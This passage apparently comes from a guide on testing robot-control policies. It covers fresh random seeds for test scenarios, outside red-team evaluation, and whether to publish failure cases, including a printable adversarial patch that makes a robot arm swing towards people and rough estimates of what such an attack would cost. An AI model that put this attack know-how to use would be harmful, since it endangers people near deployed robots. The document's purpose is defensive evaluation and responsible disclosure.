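A developer can meet both conditions by publishing the scenario-sampling program and its probabilities, freezing the policy, and only then drawing the test from a new random seed. After the test, the developer publishes the seed and every outcome so that others can check the result, and uses a new seed for the next version.

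*Mulligan* (2026), a study of how to choose training data for robots, used a similar procedure on a real arm. Each round used 50 new starting states, separate from those used to collect training data. The policies ran under anonymous labels that changed at every starting state. In simulation, the study reused the same test set across rounds, but the researchers limited the risk of tuning to it by deciding in advance which checkpoint (saved version of the policy) to test.

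A developer can still train for the published distribution when the test uses new seeds. This does no harm if the distribution matches the customer's conditions, but otherwise the policy may do well in the test and badly at the customer's site.

New seeds don't solve the problem for adversarial searches either, and Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with attacks used in training. For a deployment report, it is therefore worth paying an outside team that chooses its own method.

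### Handing failure cases to attackers

A detailed report could help someone make the robot fail. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, acknowledges this risk in its ethics statement. It reports the attacker's assumed abilities and the cases where defences failed, but recommends reviewing the attack files for potential misuse before releasing them.

Carlini and colleagues put more weight on openness and recommend releasing code and trained models so that others can find mistakes. They mention one team that spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them.

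A failure scenario is a poor secret by their two tests, because the developer can't replace it without repairing the policy, and an attacker who can query the policy may find it independently. In the invented example, a search run takes five GPU-hours and succeeds about 15% of the time, so an attacker with a copy of the policy and the simulator would need about 33 GPU-hours on average. Secrecy would hardly delay that attacker. It would give more protection against someone who has neither and can only experiment on a robot in a public place.

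The risk also depends on the kind of failure. Knowing that an arm misses dark objects under a low lamp helps its owner but is of little use to a stranger who can't enter the warehouse. A printable patch that makes the arm swing towards people is much more dangerous, because anyone could copy it.

For a patch like that, the developer can publish the attack budget, the permitted changes and the success rate while withholding the image. Customers need a warning and a temporary safeguard immediately, and an outside evaluator should receive the image file to check the result. The developer can publish the image once a repaired policy has withstood a new search for attacks and customers have installed it.
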